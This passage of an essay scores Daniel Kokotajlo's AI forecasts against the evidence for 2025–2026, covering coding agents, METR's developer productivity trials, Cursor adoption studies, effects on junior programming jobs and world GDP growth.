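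OpenAI's data on its own research look less dramatic. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Agents can do months of work on some projects but succeed only about half the time on some tasks that take an afternoon, mostly because the tasks differ in kind. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons were about 20 times longer on well-specified, easily checked software and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. A researcher's request often leaves the goal partly unstated, and tests can't show whether the agent chose a sensible experiment.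 How long current agents can work unsupervised therefore depends heavily on whether they can check the result.

### Coding came before shopping

Kokotajlo's main example of a useful assistant was one that buys a USB stick, but agents could rebuild large programs before many people trusted them to buy things. OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that such agents did not attract many users.

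Like Kokotajlo, Cotra got the order wrong. Looking back on a 2023 debate about AI timelines, she wrote that she had once again overestimated how much practical use non-programmers would get from AI. She had expected agents to be able to book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple goods before they could do coding tasks of an hour or more.

Besides the training method, programming has practical advantages for agents. A programmer can inspect a change before accepting it and undo it afterwards, while a wrong purchase costs money and a badly worded email can't be unsent. The files and tools a coding agent needs are also on one computer, in text form, whereas a shopping agent has to deal with websites that change their layout, ask for passwords and sometimes try to keep bots out.

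Assistants for people who don't write code arrived in 2026. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, in January. Anthropic said in its filing that Cowork spread faster than Claude Code had at the same age, but business users who don't write code still spend less than $75 a month on average, as Rijo reports. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and buy things, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse. Sign-ups are weak evidence that an agent does useful work, but the smart buyer did become a mass-market product in roughly the year Kokotajlo gave for working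 assistants.

### Kokotajlo's later forecasts about coding

Kokotajlo began treating coding as the key test well before these products succeeded. In the comments on the same 2023 debate, he proposed a possible bet with another participant, Ege Erdil, on when AI assistants could replace the engineers that Kokotajlo, who doesn't write code, would need to run his machine learning experiments. He would design the experiments, and the AI would write and debug the code. He thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15.

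*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, centres on a scenario in which AI companies automate programming first and use that automation to speed up their own research. Claude Code's preview had been out for more than a month by then, so coding was a much easier field to pick than it would have been in 2021.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 GitHub problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Time horizons for coding grew at 1.04 times the speed predicted by the model behind the forecast, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown in the published graph, which contained an error. Overall, the group estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

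Kokotajlo's group judged its general description of coding agents more favourably. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would make substantial changes on their own but often bungle tasks, and the group thought real agents might have been slightly more reliable than that. The group was grading its own work, but its account shows the misses clearly, including that it was too optimistic about the speed of coding progress in 2025.

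### Marks for claims 4 and 5

The general part of claim 4 holds up very well. Much of the progress in 2025 came from models that worked for longer and from reinforcement learning on whole runs, including their use of tools. The line about size is harder to check because companies keep their training runs secret. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company did a substantially larger run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, but it says its uncertainty is extremely wide. Most agents also had a simpler structure than the word "bureaucracy" suggests. None of this seems serious enough to justify taking off a mark, so this part gets **2 × 4 = 8**.

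The Diplomacy part gets a 0 for correctness, so it scores 0 overall regardless of difficulty. Counting games as a loose stand-in for any task with a clear reward would be too generous, because Kokotajlo chose a particular game, made it the centerpiece of 2025 and described the assistants of 2026 as developing from it. He now rejects that account.

Claim 5 is right about the outcome. Assistants do serious economic work in 2026, especially in software and increasingly in offices. Kokotajlo's date was somewhat late for coding, since businesses were already spending heavily on agents in the second half of 2025. The claim still scores **2 × 3 = 6** because he was writing about assistants in general, and most of them weren't doing such work until 2026. Someone who applied "finally" strictly to programmers could reasonably call it a near miss and give it 1 × 3 = 3. The predicted route from Diplomacy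 scores 0 here too.

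## 2025 and 2026: what the tools did to output, jobs and growth

Programmers spent heavily on coding agents in 2025, yet the year's most careful experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Later evidence points to gains, but much smaller than the growth in AI-written code would suggest. The clearest effect on jobs is slower hiring, particularly of junior programmers.

### METR's trial

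*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When allowed to use AI, most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, they could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces, a possible problem with the Copilot trials that counted pull requests.

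Across the 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's results, while developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the slowdown was greater on jobs the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time. The sample of sixteen developers was also small. The finding that developers misjudged how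 AI affected their speed seems more general, and it's a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust its results. The estimates that METR (2026) published are these:

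| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial points to a speedup, but both of its confidence intervals include zero. Its main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty.

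Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, but if the developer submits only the five tasks that it doesn't help with, the experiment measures no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speedup might have been larger on the tasks they never submitted.

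METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. But it had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

Some developers turned down $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves because they would have had to do half of it without AI. Their refusals are a stronger sign of reliance than a survey answer, and Kokotajlo's story never mentions this reliance. They don't prove that AI made these developers much faster, since participants in the first trial also liked a tool that slowed them down. Some developers find the work less tiring with AI.

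METR has since tried other methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and asked about value as well as speed, because AI may speed up work that has little value, such as building a dashboard the worker didn't need. METR (2026) also analysed transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst treats that range as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

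The latest result, from November, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the central estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. This is some evidence that agents help skilled people a great deal, but the report measures progress in models, which also depends on computing power and research ideas. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

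### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

Two studies of Cursor follow whole organizations or projects, so they avoid the problem of developers who hold back tasks. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared organizations that already used Cursor with others that did not, before and after the agent became the default way to generate code. He estimates that the change raised weekly merged pull requests by 39%. The share that developers later reversed did not rise significantly, which is some reassurance about quality.

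*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. The researchers identified 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, by searching for the settings files that its users often add. They compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the researchers' statistical models suggest that they slowed later work.

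The two results are compatible. Sarkar studied organizations that use Cursor at work, while half of the projects in the GitHub sample had three contributors or fewer. Small projects may have nobody who insists on cleaning up after a burst of new code. Most projects in the sample had also adopted Cursor before its agent became the default, so the study provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026. Neither study used random assignment, so both results depend on how well the comparison group shows what would have happened without the tool.

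### From more code to more software

By Amdahl's law, a programmer who writes code four times as fast may finish the product only slightly sooner. Checking unfamiliar code reduces the gain further. Consider a feature that takes 40 hours, with made-up but plausible figures:

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and discussion | 16 | 16 |
| Writing code | 12 | 3 |
| Testing and review | 12 | 15 |
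| Total | 40 | 34 |

The programmer delivers the feature about 1.18 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, delivery would be only 1.29 times as fast, compared with about 1.4 times without the extra review.

Programmers do report a shift of this kind. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing was the only one of six kinds of work on which engineers reported spending more time on average. Among the 88 people whose ratings could be compared across both surveys, the balance moved significantly from creating code towards checking it. Engineers generally felt more productive, but many found it harder to concentrate without interruption and said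 the work took more mental effort. The results are self-reported, and four in ten people in the sample lived in New Zealand.

By 2026 the extra checking had shown up in companies' records too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, summarizes data that the software company Faros collected from 22,000 developers. It reports that individual output was still higher in May, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. By August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

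The fixed list of tasks in the table can also understate the gain, because people change what they do when code becomes cheap. They can run an extra experiment instead of debating which one to run, for example. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to allow for this after Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If *M* is the increase in code and *β* the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, a standard economic model gives a gain in each researcher's output of

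*M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

assuming they used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else. Under a strict bottleneck, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, code output could never have more than doubled. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are using code in new ways.

Some of that code may be padding. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they had AI. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves about a 4.4-fold rise in code, for which the formula gives a 2.1-fold gain. Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, which tends to be less valuable. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic's researchers are among the heaviest users of AI, so the typical programmer has probably gained much less.

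Estimates based on finished work have a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long the merged pull requests of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's estimated total exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, so Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved.

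By late 2026, heavy use of the tools has probably produced worthwhile gains for many programmers and large ones for some. The evidence doesn't support a single multiplier for the whole profession.

### Programming jobs

Claim 6, that AI will probably create more programming jobs than it destroys in the short term, is hard to judge. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,687,890 software developers in 2025 (Raymond and Dillon, 2026, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*). Its earlier surveys counted about 1.36 million in 2021, 1.53 million in 2022 and 1.66 million in 2023. The total rose by more than a fifth from 2021 to 2023, then by about 2% from 2023 to 2025. Each survey pools three years of responses, so the real slowdown was probably sharper and earlier. The Bureau counts "computer programmers" separately, a category that was shrinking long before Copilot and had 92,230 people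 in 2025.

AI can't explain the start of the slowdown, because advertised software jobs were already falling when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Technology companies had hired very quickly in 2021 and early 2022, when interest rates were near zero. The Federal Reserve then began raising rates in March 2022 and took them above 5% in 2023, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive for many firms.

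In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records covering millions of American workers to look for an effect of AI within companies. The November 2025 version finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed ones. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole company, so a firm that cut back everywhere because of interest rates would not produce this result. But a normal downturn still could, if companies that need to save money stop hiring young programmers first. In Raymond and Dillon's data, junior hiring does rise and fall more with the economy than senior hiring.

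Other studies find little change across the workforce. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT was released. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found average effects on pay and hours close to zero. These results are evidence against widespread job losses, but they don't rule out the narrower effect that the Stanford economists describe, because young workers in a few occupations have little effect on an average.

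Raymond and Dillon have the best evidence on cause and effect. Their study, presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2026, covers 5,425 large companies that already paid for GitHub's business software. Each company's contract review date was set before the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023, and GitHub could use the review to sell Copilot. Companies with earlier dates therefore tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. The comparison also removes the effects of anything that affected all companies in the same month, including interest rates.

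A review raised the chance of having Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points. It also lowered technical hiring by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, that whole fall comes from the roughly one in five companies that adopted because of it. The effect on those companies is

−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45,

which converts to a fall of about 36%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%. The 95% intervals are very wide, from 3% to 65% for all technical hiring and from 1% to 85% for junior engineers. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whose work Copilot doesn't touch, did not fall.

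Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures, or in the number of technical staff after a year. Companies hired fewer applicants and kept their existing staff. Some of the applicants they turned away presumably found work elsewhere, which a study of adopting companies can't measure. The data also end in June 2025, when agents had only just arrived. Dillon works at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a fall in hiring doesn't make the product look good. Wilmers and colleagues found a similar change at Anthropic, where junior roles have become a smaller share of technical hiring.

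A fair test of claim 6 would count the jobs that AI creates as well as those it removes. The new jobs include programmers at AI companies, at startups that could not have afforded to build their product before, and at ordinary firms that order more software because it costs less. If each programmer becomes 25% more productive, employment stays the same only if the amount of software people pay for also grows by 25%. Nobody has measured that growth well enough to say whether AI has created more jobs than it has removed. Kokotajlo never defined "short term". If he meant the first two or three years, the rise in developers' employment is at least consistent with his forecast, although the hiring boom explains much of it. Since then, the evidence on junior developers has counted against him. Claim 6 is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so it gets **1 × 2 = 2**, with low confidence.

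### World growth

Claim 7 is easier to score. In *What 2026 looks like*, AI's effect on GDP is too small to detect in 2024, and world growth has still not sped up by 2026. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy had grown by 3.3% in 2025 and forecast the same for 2026, below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7%.

AI has clearly added to growth in the United States, but mostly through construction and equipment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the net effect, because many of the chips in the equipment are imported, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. Higher productivity, by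 contrast, means that people produce more in the same number of hours.

Even a large improvement in programming would be hard to spot in figures for world output. Suppose software development makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 20% more productive over two years. That adds about 0.4% to total output, or 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary changes in trade or energy prices could easily hide. The absence of a boom is therefore very weak evidence about whether Cursor or Claude Code works.

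For the claim to be true, some workers must also have lost their jobs to automation. The best example comes from outside programming. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let him cut customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so he had a reason to credit them, but it's unlikely that every claim of this kind is false. Claim 7 gets **2 × 2 = 4**. The verdict on growth is close to certain, even though final figures for 2026 won't exist until next year. The evidence for the verdict on lost jobs is much thinner.
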